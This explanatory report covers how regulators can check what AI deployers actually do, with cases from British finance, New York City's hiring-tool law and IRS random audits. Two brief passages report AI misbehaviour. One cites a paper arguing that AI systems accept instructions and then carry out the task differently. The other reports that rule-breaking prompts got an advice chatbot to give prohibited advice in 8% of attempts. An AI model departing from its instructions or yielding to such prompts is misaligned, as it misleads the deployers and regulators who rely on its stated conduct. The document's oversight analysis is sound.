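# How regulators can discover what AI deployers actually do rather than what they report

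## Why reports and practice differ, and what tools regulators have

Firms use artificial intelligence to decide who gets a loan, sort job applications, answer customers and monitor staff. Regulators need to know what these systems do, but most of what they know comes from the firms' own filings, written policies, survey answers and incident notices. This is self-report, meaning anything the regulator knows only because the firm said it. Self-report costs little and much of it is accurate, but a regulator with no other evidence cannot tell which parts are accurate. Financial and consumer regulators faced this problem long before AI, and they have ways to check what firms tell them, such as posing as customers or using legal powers to demand records.

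A lender might screen applicants for personal loans with a model it bought from a software company. The model scores each applicant from the application and credit history, and the lender turns down everyone below a certain score. The software company is the provider, the organisation that develops an AI system or model and supplies it. The lender is the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system in its own activity. A bank that builds its own scoring model and uses it to screen applicants is both provider and deployer.

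In Britain the lender's regulator would be the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how financial firms treat their customers. The software company may well be beyond a financial regulator's reach. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, surveyed authorities for *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), and they said outside AI providers were hard to monitor for this reason. Firms also buy in many of the AI systems that matter most to them. A survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, described in DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), found that bought-in systems made up 53% of the AI systems that firms rated highly material, up from 35% two years earlier.

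### Four ways a report can mislead

Suppose the lender sends its regulator a short description of the scoring model, the model's accuracy, and a policy requiring a staff member to review every refusal.

The description may leave a system out. For example, the lender's call-centre software may have gained a feature that ranks callers by how likely they are to repay, without the compliance department noticing. In a 2024 survey covered in Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*, British financial firms placed embedded or "hidden" models among the risks they expected to grow most over three years. Firms may also omit systems because definitions of AI differ. The Financial Stability Board found that some authorities use the OECD's or the EU AI Act's definition, others use their own, and a few have none, so one lender may list a statistical scorecard that another leaves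 out in good faith. Legal scope can also be unclear. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of rules for the most advanced AI, describes a blurred border between exempt "research" and regulated "deployment", which can let systems in daily internal use escape the rules entirely. Some firms will also leave a system out deliberately to avoid the regulator's questions.

A written policy may also describe something that nobody does. For example, an employee who reviews refusals might get several hundred a day and click "agree" on all of them. The employee knows this, and perhaps a manager does, but the person who wrote to the regulator may not. According to DIGIT, 94% of the firms that completed the full British survey had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring of their systems and about half reported periodic reviews.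 A firm that has a policy but no monitoring has little basis for telling a regulator that the policy is followed.

An AI system may itself depart from its deployer's policy. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) argues that AI systems accept instructions about how to do a task and then do it some other way, and that developers should expect this wherever training rewards only what a system writes. The paper recommends recording what systems do instead of relying on firmer promises. It cites as models the flight recorder and the American accounting law passed after Enron collapsed, which subjected companies' internal controls to audit as well as their final accounts.

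A report can also become inaccurate without anyone lying, because the system changes after the report is written. *Governance-as-Code* (2026), a paper on automated compliance checks, gives the example of a chatbot that offered advice in a regulated field, answered 12,000 queries a day and drew on a library of 84,000 documents. The operator rebuilt the library every week without reassessing the risk. Over six weeks, three rebuilds raised the rate of invented answers from 3.2% to 7.1% on a fixed set of 500 test questions, but the system's official fact sheet did not change. If ordinary queries produced invented answers at the same rates, the increase would be roughly 470 a day.

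Finally, the system may treat some users differently from others. The lender's accuracy figure can be correct for all applicants together but badly wrong for those with short credit histories or from one part of the country. Usually the model has picked up the pattern from past lending, and the lender has never broken its figures down far enough to see it. A lender could also hide the difference deliberately. Brookings' *The AI regulatory toolbox* (2023) warns that loosely worded disclosure rules let companies pick the statistics that make them look good.

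None of these four gaps between reports and practice requires intent, although a firm can create any of them on purpose. Only particular forms require it, such as when a firm conceals a system it knows it should declare, or recognises a tester and treats that person better than a customer. This affects the choice of method, because the threat of a fine may make a dishonest lender more truthful, but sharper questions will not help if the lender does not know the answer. A regulator that looks only for liars will also miss a good deal of harm in firms whose managers believe their reports are accurate.

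### Why AI widens the difference

Reports and practice differed before AI, but an accurate report now goes out of date faster, and a single inspection of a system proves less.

Many AI systems, especially those that generate text, give different outputs to identical requests because they choose each word partly at random. In the chatbot case, the operator had set this randomness fairly high and did not record the setting for each request. Two customers could ask the same question and receive contradictory advice, and no one could later work out why. When testers used prompts designed to break the chatbot's rules, 8% of their attempts to obtain prohibited advice succeeded. A regulator who made only one such attempt would most likely have reported that the safeguard worked. Conventional scorecards with fixed weights don't have this problem, because they always give the same application the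 same score.

Systems also change with the user and over time. A customer's history, location and earlier messages can all alter what the system returns, so a regulator's test account shows only how the system treats that account. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) similarly argues that fixed benchmark tests give a narrow view of a system whose behaviour depends on its users and on changing surroundings. Tom Mutton of the Bank of England told the UK Parliament that some of the models in finance are "very dynamic". The chatbot's operator would rebuild its library about fifty times a year. Fewer than half of the authorities that answered the Financial Stability Board collect data on AI every year, and none does so more often.

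When a lender describes a supplier's scoring model to the regulator, it may only be repeating what the supplier said. In the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), which record the views of industry members and not the Bank's policy, members described firms with limited knowledge of how a provider's model works, how its performance changes and when it will be updated, often at short notice. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report on the British survey, states that 24% of firms claimed a deep understanding of their third-party systems and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's own safety assurances. About 100 firms completed the full questionnaire. These figures are also self-reported, but firms have no obvious reason to exaggerate their ignorance.

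AI decisions can be easier to check than human ones. A loan officer may never write down the reasons for a refusal, but an AI system can keep a log of its inputs, outputs, versions and actions. A regulator with access to the model can also test it on thousands of invented applicants, which no one could do with a loan officer. These checks are possible only if someone has already turned on the log and kept the old versions, and the regulator has the legal power to obtain them.

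### The tools

*Regulatory Monitoring in the Information Economy* (2024), published by Georgetown Law, lists the tools a regulator of information systems should have: inspections, regular submissions, audits, requirements to create and keep records, follow-up questions, and experiments with full access to the system. Regulators can also sort these tools by who controls the evidence, because that determines how far a result can correct the firm's own account.

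In a covert test, the firm does not know it is dealing with a tester. Mystery shopping is a covert test in which a trained person poses as a customer and records what happens. A paired test uses two testers who are alike in all but one trait, such as sex or ethnic origin, so that the regulator can attribute a consistent difference in treatment to that trait. A compelled request legally requires the firm to provide documents, data or answers. In an on-site examination, officials always identify themselves and see staff, records and systems directly, in person or by remote access.

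| Tool | What the regulator sees | Does the firm know? | Does the firm control the evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market surveys | What many firms say about their systems | Yes | Yes, it writes the answers |
| Complaints and insiders | Harm that customers noticed; practices and papers known to staff | Often not at first | No, though it can discourage people from speaking |
| Covert tests | How the system treats the testers | No, unless it spots them | No, except by treating suspected testers differently |
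| Compelled requests | Documents, data and logs that the firm has kept | Yes | Partly: it searches for and hands over the material, under legal penalty |
| On-site examinations | Staff at work, records and live systems | Yes, often in advance | Partly: officials choose what to look at, but the firm can prepare |
| Outside auditors | Whatever the auditor's terms cover | Yes | Often, where it pays the auditor and sets the scope |

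In the lender's case, a survey would identify the scoring model, which the lender knows about, but miss the feature in the call-centre software. A refused applicant might complain, but Brookings notes that people often cannot recognise that an algorithm has treated them wrongly. A refusal letter looks much the same whether or not a model erred. An employee who has watched colleagues click "agree" all day knows more than any applicant could. Paired testers could show that the lender refuses women more often than men with the same finances, but not why.

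To learn why practice differs from the report, a regulator has to get inside the firm. Logs that the firm is compelled to hand over would show how many seconds each review of a refusal took, and an examiner could sit beside the reviewer. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems* (2021) proposes that inspectors of social media platforms assess a company's processes, partly through interviews with staff, and separately assess the outcomes, including how the algorithms behave. Its six technical methods range from reading a system's code to the "sock-puppet audit", a covert test in which researchers pose as users.

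Of the tools in the table, compelled requests and examinations let a regulator see inside a firm, but the firm knows about both. Covert tests catch the firm unprepared but show only what is visible from outside. Only insiders can reveal internal practice without warning the firm, and the regulator cannot choose when they do so. Covert testing is also weaker if a firm may lawfully interfere with it, so the Georgetown paper proposes forbidding companies to evade, discourage or corrupt tests that work from a system's inputs and outputs.

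Outside auditors are the hardest to rank. A strict audit would rank with an examination, but *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of research on AI audits, reports that work called auditing often lacks independent oversight. Brookings adds that the companies that sell audits depend on AI developers for their revenue. The word "audit" also covers anything from a document review to a full technical inspection, so a regulator who receives a clean audit report has to ask what the auditor examined.

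### How to judge a tool

A tool's usefulness depends on whether it finds things that the firm's own reports did not show, and on how much it misses. An examination that confirms what a lender already reported may be reassuring, but it adds little to what the regulator knew.

The detection rate is the share of actual violations that a method or a regulator finds. If 40 of 200 lenders break a rule and a round of covert tests on all 200 catches 10 of them, the detection rate is 25%. In practice the regulator knows only about the 10, so it has to estimate the rate. It can try the tool on cases where someone already knows the answer, or use two independent methods on the same firms and compare what each one missed. In the chatbot study, automated checks reproduced all eight problems that a manual audit had confirmed. That is good agreement with the audit, but the detection rate could still be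 below 100%, because the count excludes any problems the auditors overlooked.

Selection bias and the notice effect can both distort what a regulator finds. Selection bias arises when the firms or cases examined differ systematically from those that are not. If the regulator tests only the lenders with the most complaints, the share of violators it finds will not hold for the rest of the market, so estimating the market-wide share requires a properly drawn sample. The notice effect occurs when a firm changes its conduct because it knows when or how it will be checked. For example, the employee who reviews a lender's refusals may start reading every file carefully in the week of the inspection.

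The cooperation effect is the distortion that results when what a regulator sees depends on what firms are willing to show. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) draws its examples of good and poor practice from supervisory work, engagement with industry and the regulator's AI Lab, which includes a testing environment called a sandbox. Firms can often choose whether to join AI sandboxes, according to Brookings, and a firm with something to hide has good reason to stay out.

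Regulators also have to consider the resources each tool requires. According to Brookings, the more searching kinds of audit are far more likely to uncover flaws, but they require data scientists and secure computing that many regulators lack. *Regulatory Enforcement* (2024), from the US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, cites experts who find that regulators' tools and capacities have not kept up with AI. Among the 200 lenders, an examination that catches nine in ten violators but reaches only 10 randomly chosen firms would find about two violators, while covert tests that catch one in four but reach every lender would find 10.

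## Finding out which firms use AI, and for what

The regulator in the example of the 200 lenders already had their names, because lenders usually need a licence. But a list of licences does not show which lenders use AI. Until the regulator finds out, it cannot send testers to the right firms, demand the right logs or draw a sample of deployers. If it works from a partial list, its results will describe the firms that were easiest to find.

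The list also has to show what each firm uses AI for. A lender that uses AI to summarise meetings and one that uses it to refuse loans would both answer "yes" if asked whether they use AI, but the regulator needs to visit the second much sooner.

### Ways to build a list

A voluntary survey is quick and cheap, but many firms will not answer. Suppose 80 of the 200 lenders reply and 60 of them say they use AI. The published figure would be 75%, but the true share among all 200 could be as low as 30% if none of the other lenders uses AI, or as high as 90% if all of them do. Statisticians can weight the replies to match the market by firm size and type, but weighting won't help much if lenders didn't reply because of their AI use.

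A compulsory survey removes most of that uncertainty, because a firm that fails to answer breaks the law. But the answers are still self-reported, and a manager who doesn't know about the ranking feature in the call-centre software will leave it out in good faith.

A public register requires firms to file an entry for each system and keep it current. Unlike with a survey, rejected applicants, former staff and competitors can read the entries and notice what is missing. Registers can still be incomplete, even when a government lists its own systems. An audit by New York's State Comptroller found that New York City had no complete inventory of the AI tools its agencies use and relied on the agencies to report them, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). The city replied that its latest annual report had documented a record number of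 algorithmic tools.

Regulators can also look for indirect signs of AI use. Software suppliers name customers on their websites, and job advertisements mention the systems that new staff will run. Public purchasing records show what government bodies bought, and lawsuits sometimes describe a tool in detail. These sources are good for catching omissions because they don't depend on what the deployer tells the regulator. They don't give a reliable count of users, since suppliers advertise their best-known clients, a small firm with a cheap subscription may leave no trace, and a firm that bought a product may never have switched on its AI features. A supplier's full customer list would be far more useful. A regulator could identify hundreds of deployers with one legal demand for it, but only if it has power over the supplier.

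### New York City's hiring law

New York City tried to make deployers identify themselves to the public. Local Law 144 covers employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool", such as software that scores résumés, to hire or promote people in the city. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it on July 5, 2023.

An employer covered by Local Law 144 must hire an independent auditor every year to check the tool for bias by sex, race and ethnicity, and must post a summary of the results in the jobs section of its website. The main figure in the summary is the impact ratio. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) explains it with an example. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the women's impact ratio is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. American agencies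 generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The law sets no minimum, so an employer may publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool.

The employer must also tell candidates that it will use the tool, what the tool assesses and how to ask for an alternative. It does not have to provide one unless another law, such as a disability law, requires it. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

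About five months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues had 155 students act as job seekers and search the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices (*Null Compliance*, 2024). The students found audit reports from 18 employers, about 5%, and notices from 13, about 3%.

These figures suggest widespread noncompliance but do not prove it, because employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. Under DCWP's rules, a tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule conclusions reached in other ways. Suppose two employers buy the same résumé-scoring product. The first needs an audit because it gives the score 40% of the weight, and the interview and past experience 30% each. The second gives the interview 40%, and the score and experience 30% each, so it does not need one.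 A job seeker would see no difference between the two employers, and their hiring managers may never have written the weights down.

Wright and colleagues list seven possible explanations for an employer's silence. The employer may not use such a tool, may not know about the law, or may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool. It may still be looking for an auditor. It may have completed an audit but withheld it to limit its legal risk, sent notices by email instead of posting them, or put the documents somewhere hard to find. Only some of these break the law, and an outsider cannot tell which applies. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". Researchers can count the employers that visibly comply but cannot calculate how many break the law.

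Employers also have reasons to stay silent. According to the study, the theoretical maximum fine is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a discrimination case can cost much more. An employer whose audit shows a poor ratio can publish evidence that opponents could use against it, or conclude that its tool is out of scope. An employer can also avoid commissioning an audit and never learn the ratio. Gerchick and colleagues report that 96% of the 386 impact ratios in the student study's 13 distinct audit reports were above 0.8. The tools may be fair, or employers with bad results may have kept them private.

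In a longer search, Gerchick and colleagues looked for every audit published up to early November 2024 and found more, with 44 reports covering 116 audits. Those reports still covered only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. An industry report found that more than 98% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants, but not all of that software scores people or falls under the law, so the gap does not measure violations.

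The search took six researchers hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central collection of audits. They went through careers pages, privacy policies and auditors' websites, where one report often led to others by the same auditor. Some employers and auditors posted each year's audit at the same web address, overwriting the previous one. One report disappeared from its website before the team could verify its data. An inspector checking whether an employer had complied the year before would face the same problem.

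#### The Comptroller's review

In December 2025 the State Comptroller published a review that called DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". DCWP had looked at the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). If all 17 were real and included the one DCWP found, DCWP had caught at most about 6% of the problems at these companies. The law firm also reports that DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office when it judged possible violations.

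Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that DCWP took the 32 companies from Cornell University and American Civil Liberties Union publications listing employers with published audits. All 32 had therefore already identified themselves. The 17 potential problems, involving matters such as the auditors' independence and the data they used, arose among some of the city's most forthcoming employers. They don't show how many other employers should have published an audit but didn't.

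Complaints did not supply the missing information. DCWP received only two about hiring tools in the two years, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide from RiskTemplate, a company that sells compliance templates. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) also reports very few. The Comptroller's staff tested the complaint process by making 12 calls to 311, the city's public information line. By RiskTemplate's count, three calls reached DCWP, eight went to the State Department of Labor, and in one the operator told the caller to complain to the employer. Because most test calls never reached DCWP, the two complaints reveal almost nothing about how employers behave.

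DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to use interviews and demonstrations of the tools. But Timko and Schmidt report that it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. The city may be right that most employers comply, but those steps were the most likely to show whether they do.

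Sources disagree about how much further the city could have gone. *Null Compliance* describes a law that depends on complaints and gives DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative. Timko and Schmidt, summarising the Comptroller, say that the law allows proactive enforcement and that the city seldom used it. DCWP's check of the 32 companies shows that it could at least read public websites without a complaint. However, officials cannot tell from a website whether an employer that discloses nothing uses a covered tool. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) lists subpoenas among the commissioner's general powers, but officials would still have to choose which employers to send them to.

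#### Changes in 2026

DCWP became more active under Sam Levine, a former federal consumer-protection official who became commissioner in January 2026. Hiring tools were not an obvious early priority, and Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026), written in April, covers hidden fees, subscriptions and gig work but does not mention Local Law 144. By October Levine had set out an AI strategy that stressed enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). In November WilmerHale advised companies to inventory their automated hiring tools, and reported that the department had more money and staff and a new research and analytics division.

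Enforcement is much easier when the regulator has a list of firms. Early in the year, DCWP (2026) sent compliance notices to more than 270 registered employment agencies in one week, as part of a campaign against agencies that exploit job seekers. It could not have done the same for employers that use hiring tools, because there is no register of those employers.

Newer state laws rely on notices to individuals, which do not give the regulator a list of firms using AI either. Cunningham and Witt describe an Illinois law that has required employers to tell employees about AI in employment decisions since January 2026, although the state has postponed the detailed rules. From October 2027, Connecticut's law will require notices to include the tool's trade name and the sources of its data. If a few applicants sent their notices to the regulator, it would learn which products were in use and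 could ask the suppliers who else had bought them.

### What financial regulators learned by asking

Financial regulators can question every firm they license, but they have mostly questioned small groups. In *Beware the gap* (2024), the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) reviewed 23 licensed firms in banking, credit, insurance and financial advice. The firms reported 624 uses of AI that were live or in development in December 2023, an average of 27 each. Of these uses, 57% were less than two years old or still in development. ASIC then met 12 of the firms to discuss how they managed the risks. Of the 23 firms, 61% planned to use more AI within a year, and nearly half had no policy that considered fairness or bias towards consumers.

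The firms averaged 27 uses each, so a list needs to record more than whether each firm uses AI. The 23 firms are too few and too varied to show how much AI the whole Australian industry uses. The total also includes only uses that the firms themselves named. Meetings with managers can reveal that a firm governs its known systems badly, but they are unlikely to uncover systems the managers have forgotten or never knew about.

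In Britain, 75% of the 118 firms that answered the 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA said they already used AI. About 100 firms completed the full questionnaire in the latest edition, while the FCA regulates roughly 40,000. Large banks and insurers serve many customers, so a survey of 100 firms can still cover much of the market by value, but regulators learn little from it about small lenders and brokers.

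The British results are also self-reported, but the regulator can check a supplier's name against contracts. Because firms buy so many of their most important systems from outside suppliers, asking each firm for the supplier and product name would let the regulator find groups of firms that depend on the same model. It could then ask each supplier for a list of its customers and compare that with what the firms reported.

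### AI used only inside a company

AI that a company uses only on its own operations or staff, unlike AI used on customers or job applicants, may leave no trace outside the company. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* describes this problem for companies that build the most advanced models. Users report faults in a system that a company sells, researchers test it and journalists write about it, but outsiders learn only what the company chooses to disclose about a system it keeps to itself. A regulator may then need information to show that the law applies, but have no power to demand that information until it has shown that the law applies.

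The same circular problem can arise with an ordinary deployer. Suppose a warehouse company uses software to rank workers for dismissal, and the law lets inspectors demand records from any company that uses AI this way. The dismissed workers receive a letter signed by a manager. An inspector who suspects that software chose the workers needs evidence to demand the records, but only the records contain that evidence.

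The paper compares four sets of rules, none of which fully solves the problem. A proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let officials request code, data and the model itself, but they would need to know which companies to ask. New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to register themselves, but not each internal system. California's SB 53 has no register. Both state laws require developers to summarise their internal use every quarter, but leave key terms such as "extensively" undefined, so a developer could decide that its use falls below the threshold. The EU's AI Act appears to cover systems that a company puts into service for its own use, except those built and used solely for scientific research.

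The problem is less severe for most deployers than for the developers in the paper. A warehouse company usually buys its software, so the supplier has a record of the sale, and the company's workers may see the rankings on a supervisor's screen. A financial regulator can also question a firm without first proving that it uses AI, when the power to ask comes from the firm's licence. Lawmakers could do the same elsewhere by tying the duty to answer to something visible, such as a company's sector or number of employees. Many companies with no AI would then have the burden of filling in a form, but their form can be very short.

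### How to run a census

A census asks every firm in a market and then checks some of the answers. A workable one would go as follows:

1. The regulator starts from a list that exists for another reason, such as licences or payroll registrations, so that a firm's duty to reply does not depend on whether it uses AI.
2. It asks about decisions instead of "AI". A lender would say whether any software scores, ranks, sorts or recommends applicants, borrowers in arrears or staff. This avoids arguments about definitions and makes the lender look at software that nobody bought as AI.
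3. For each "yes", the firm gives the supplier, product and version, the number of people affected in the past year, what staff do with the output, and whether the system keeps a log.
4. Every firm has to answer, and a named manager signs. A firm with no such software states "none". A firm that believes its software falls outside the law describes the software and gives its reason.
5. The regulator compares the answers with suppliers' customer lists, job advertisements, purchasing records and lawsuits, and questions any firm whose answer does not fit.
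6. It draws a random sample of the firms that answered "none" and checks them. Officials read the software invoices and watch employees handle real cases from arrival to decision. Watching matters because an employee who pastes applications into a free chatbot leaves no invoice.
7. Firms update their entries when they add, replace or substantially change a system, and the regulator keeps dated copies of the old entries.

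The fourth step would have made the biggest difference in New York, where the students found no audit report for 373 of the 391 employers. If those 373 had been required to file a signed "none" or a reason for exemption, the city would have had a statement to test from each one that filed, and any that filed nothing would have been in breach.

The random check in the sixth step shows how far to trust the rest of the list. Suppose 60 of the 200 lenders answer "none", officials check 20 of those 60, and three turn out to use AI to screen applicants. That 15% rate suggests about nine hidden users among the 60. With only 20 checks, the estimate is rough. Even if officials found no users, there could easily be several among the 40 lenders they did not check.

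The method suits AI well if the questions cover embedded features and the entries stay current. Most of the work is in the checks. At two working days each, 20 checks would take an official about 300 hours. By comparison, Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours finding and processing 44 reports that employers were supposed to display prominently.

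## How to choose whom to check, and what the results can show

Suppose the regulator has a census list of 1,000 deployers and enough examiners to visit 190 of them this year. It can visit the firms people have complained about, visit those where it expects the worst problems, or draw names at random. The choice affects how many violations the examiners find and determines whether the regulator can generalize from those 190 firms to the rest.

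### Complaints, risk scores and random draws

Complaints lead examiners to firms where someone has already noticed a problem, so a visit has a good chance of finding a violation. But complaints are a poor measure of how common violations are across the market, because their number depends on how many customers a firm has, whether they can see the harm, and whether they know where to report it. A lender whose chatbot insults people will get complaints, but applicants whom a scoring model wrongly marks down may never complain.

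In risk-based selection, the regulator scores each firm using information it already has, such as the kind of decision the AI makes, the number of people affected and past violations, and then visits the firms with the highest scores. If the scores are accurate, inspectors find more violations per visit than they would by choosing firms at random. But much of the information comes from the firms themselves. *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, shows how badly self-reports can misclassify people. An estimated 1.9 million American taxpayers a year reported losses or no income in 2014 and 2015. Audits of a random sample implied that about 37% of them belonged in a higher income group, sometimes a much higher one. A rule that picked audits by reported income would have put all of those people in the wrong group.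 A deployer that describes its résumé-ranking tool as "administrative support" could get a low risk score the same way.

A regulator usually finds the fewest violations per visit when it chooses firms at random, because most of those firms have done nothing to attract attention. But it knows each firm's chance of being chosen, so it can estimate how many violations there are among the firms it didn't visit.

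### Weighting the results

The regulator's risk score flags 100 of the 1,000 deployers as high-risk. Examiners visit all 100 and find that 40 violate the rules. They also visit 90 firms drawn at random from the other 900 and find that 9 violate the rules. In total, 49 of the 190 firms visited, or 26%, are violators. If the regulator announced that 26% of deployers break the rules, its figure would be about twice as high as the evidence supports, because more than half of the visits went to firms it already suspected.

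To correct for this, the regulator weights each firm by one divided by its chance of selection. Every high-risk firm was certain to be selected, so each violator in that group counts once. Each of the other firms had a chance of 90 in 900, or one in ten, so each violator found there counts as ten. The estimate is (40 × 1) + (9 × 10) = 130 violators among the 1,000 deployers, or 13%.

The general formula, called the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, adds up y/π for every firm visited, where y is 1 for a violator and 0 otherwise, and π is the firm's chance of selection. It also works when firms have different chances, for instance when the regulator makes large lenders five times as likely to be picked as small ones.

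The 13% is an estimate, because 90 of the 130 violators are extrapolated from nine firms. By the usual approximation, its 95% interval runs from roughly 8% to 18%. Halving the width of that interval would take about four times as many random visits, or somewhat fewer once the sample covers a large part of the 900.

The risk score in this example works well, since a visit to a flagged firm is four times as likely to find a violation as a visit to another firm. But 69% of the estimated violators are outside the flagged group. A regulator that visited only the 100 flagged firms would have caught 40 violators with far fewer visits, but would have had no way of knowing about the estimated 90 others.

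Weighting works only if every firm had a known chance of selection above zero. The regulator cannot weight visits prompted by complaints, because it doesn't know how likely a violator's customers were to complain. It also cannot weight visits that a manager chose on instinct. A deployer missing from the list had no chance of selection, so no weight can make up for its absence. Refusals distort the estimate too, as they do in a voluntary survey. If the firms that put off their visit have the worst systems, the rest will make the market look better than it is.

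### How past enforcement misdirects inspectors

Risk scores usually draw on records of earlier violations, and those records depend on where inspectors went before. Suppose 20% of banks and 20% of brokers break a rule, but the regulator made 75 of last year's 100 visits to banks and 25 to brokers. If inspectors catch every violator they visit, they will find about 15 at banks and 5 at brokers. If the regulator then divides each year's visits in proportion to the violations on file, banks will again get 75 visits and brokers 25. After five years the files will contain about 75 violations by banks and 25 by brokers, and banks will appear three times as risky. If the regulator instead sends every inspector to the sector with more recorded violations, it will stop visiting brokers and collect no evidence that could correct the mistake.

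Dividing violations by visits solves this simple version, because it gives 20% for both sectors. It doesn't help if inspectors pick banks on suspicion and brokers at random, or if they search harder at firms with a bad record. A firm that inspectors have never visited also has no violations on file, and a scoring model trained on the files can easily treat that as a sign of compliance.

Regulators have good reasons to return to known offenders. American environmental inspectors visit plants classed as high-priority violators much more often than compliant plants, and the prospect of extra inspections gives managers a reason to stay out of that class. But the resulting files are not a representative sample of the market. With AI, they may also concern the wrong conduct. A lender's old fines for rude call-centre staff are little help in judging its new scoring model, and a start-up that screens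 thousands of tenants may have no file.

A few random visits each year give a regulator evidence that does not depend on its earlier choices about whom to check. According to GAO, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax authority, uses the results of its random audits to update the models that help it select returns for ordinary audits.

### What tax authorities learn from random audits

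The IRS audits a random sample of individual tax returns through its National Research Program. The sample is stratified, meaning the agency sorts returns into groups, for example by income or self-employment, and draws at random from each. It uses the results to estimate the tax gap, the difference between the tax people owe and the tax they pay on time. For 2014 to 2016, it estimated the gap at $496 billion a year, about 15% of the tax owed.

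The audits also showed that taxpayers misreported about 1% of income that third parties such as employers also reported in detail to the IRS, but about 55% of income with little or no outside report. A difference this large supports checking deployers' answers against suppliers' customer lists, although this was not an experiment and wages differ from business income in other ways.

The auditors found that about 65% of people with income from their own business had understated it, by $13,500 on average, while 7.5% had overstated it, by about $3,500. Audits aimed at unpaid tax would seldom pick people who overstate their income, so an agency that relied on such audits would overestimate how much money it was losing.

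The programme is expensive and slow. The first sample, for tax year 2001, contained about 45,000 returns. Later samples had 12,500 to 14,200 a year, until a shortage of resources cut them to about 3,400 in 2016 and 4,000 in most years since. Officials told GAO that the smaller samples would make the estimates less certain. The sample for one tax credit for low earners fell from more than 2,500 returns to fewer than 500. The estimate for 2014 to 2016 did not come out until October 2022. CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds* reported that audits collected $3.5 billion less in fiscal 2025 as the agency lost thousands of auditors and other staff. According to *IRS delays release of latest Tax Gap amount* (Bell, 2026), the IRS delayed its next tax gap figure in September 2026.

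To get more from fewer audits, the IRS began a pilot that combines random and targeted selection. An AI model scores each return for the risk and likely size of an error. For tax year 2021, the agency drew 1,500 returns from groups that covered the whole population and were arranged to pick up errors that were new or that auditors had not seen recently. It then chose 2,500 more that seemed likely to produce a large change in tax. This resembles the regulator's plan for its 190 visits, and it needs the same care with records. GAO found that the IRS had dropped its old sampling method before evaluating the new one, and that it had no set of documents complete enough for an analyst to run or update the models. If an agency cannot reconstruct how it chose its cases, it may be unable to work out the weights.

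The IRS is also looking for ways to combine random audits with ordinary ones. Erard notes in *Compliance Measurement and Workload Selection with Operational Audit Data* that random studies leave gaps in time. An earlier IRS programme studied individuals only about every three years, which made it hard to tell what happened in between. Ordinary audits take place every year, but estimating compliance from them requires a model of how the agency selected them, and the estimate is only as good as that model.

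### How many tests a rare failure needs

Once examiners have chosen a firm, they have to sample again, because no one can read every conversation a chatbot has or every decision a scoring model makes. If a chatbot fails in a share p of conversations, it has a 1 − p chance of passing one test and a (1 − p)^n chance of passing n independent tests. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n.

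If a failure occurs in 0.5% of conversations, a regulator needs to check about 598 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, because 0.995^598 is about 0.05. The advice chatbot described in *Governance-as-Code* answered 12,000 queries a day, so a 0.5% failure rate would mean 60 failures a day.

| Share of conversations that fail | Failures a day at 12,000 queries | Tests for a 95% chance of seeing one |
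|---|---|---|
| 5% | 600 | 59 |
| 1% | 120 | 299 |
| 0.5% | 60 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 12 | 2,995 |

The same arithmetic gives an upper limit on the failure rate when the tests find no failures. If 300 tests produce none, the regulator can solve (1 − p)^300 = 0.05 to find the failure rate p that would leave a 5% chance of that result, which is about 1%. Dividing three by the number of tests gives roughly the same limit. The regulator can then report with 95% confidence that the chatbot fails in no more than about 1% of conversations like those tested, which still allows up to 120 failures a day.

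These figures assume independent tests, but conversations from the same account often resemble each other because they share that account's history and location. The within-account correlation, ρ, measures this resemblance. It is 0 when conversations from one account are no more alike than any others, and 1 when they all turn out the same way. With m conversations per account, the regulator divides the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ to get the equivalent number of independent tests.

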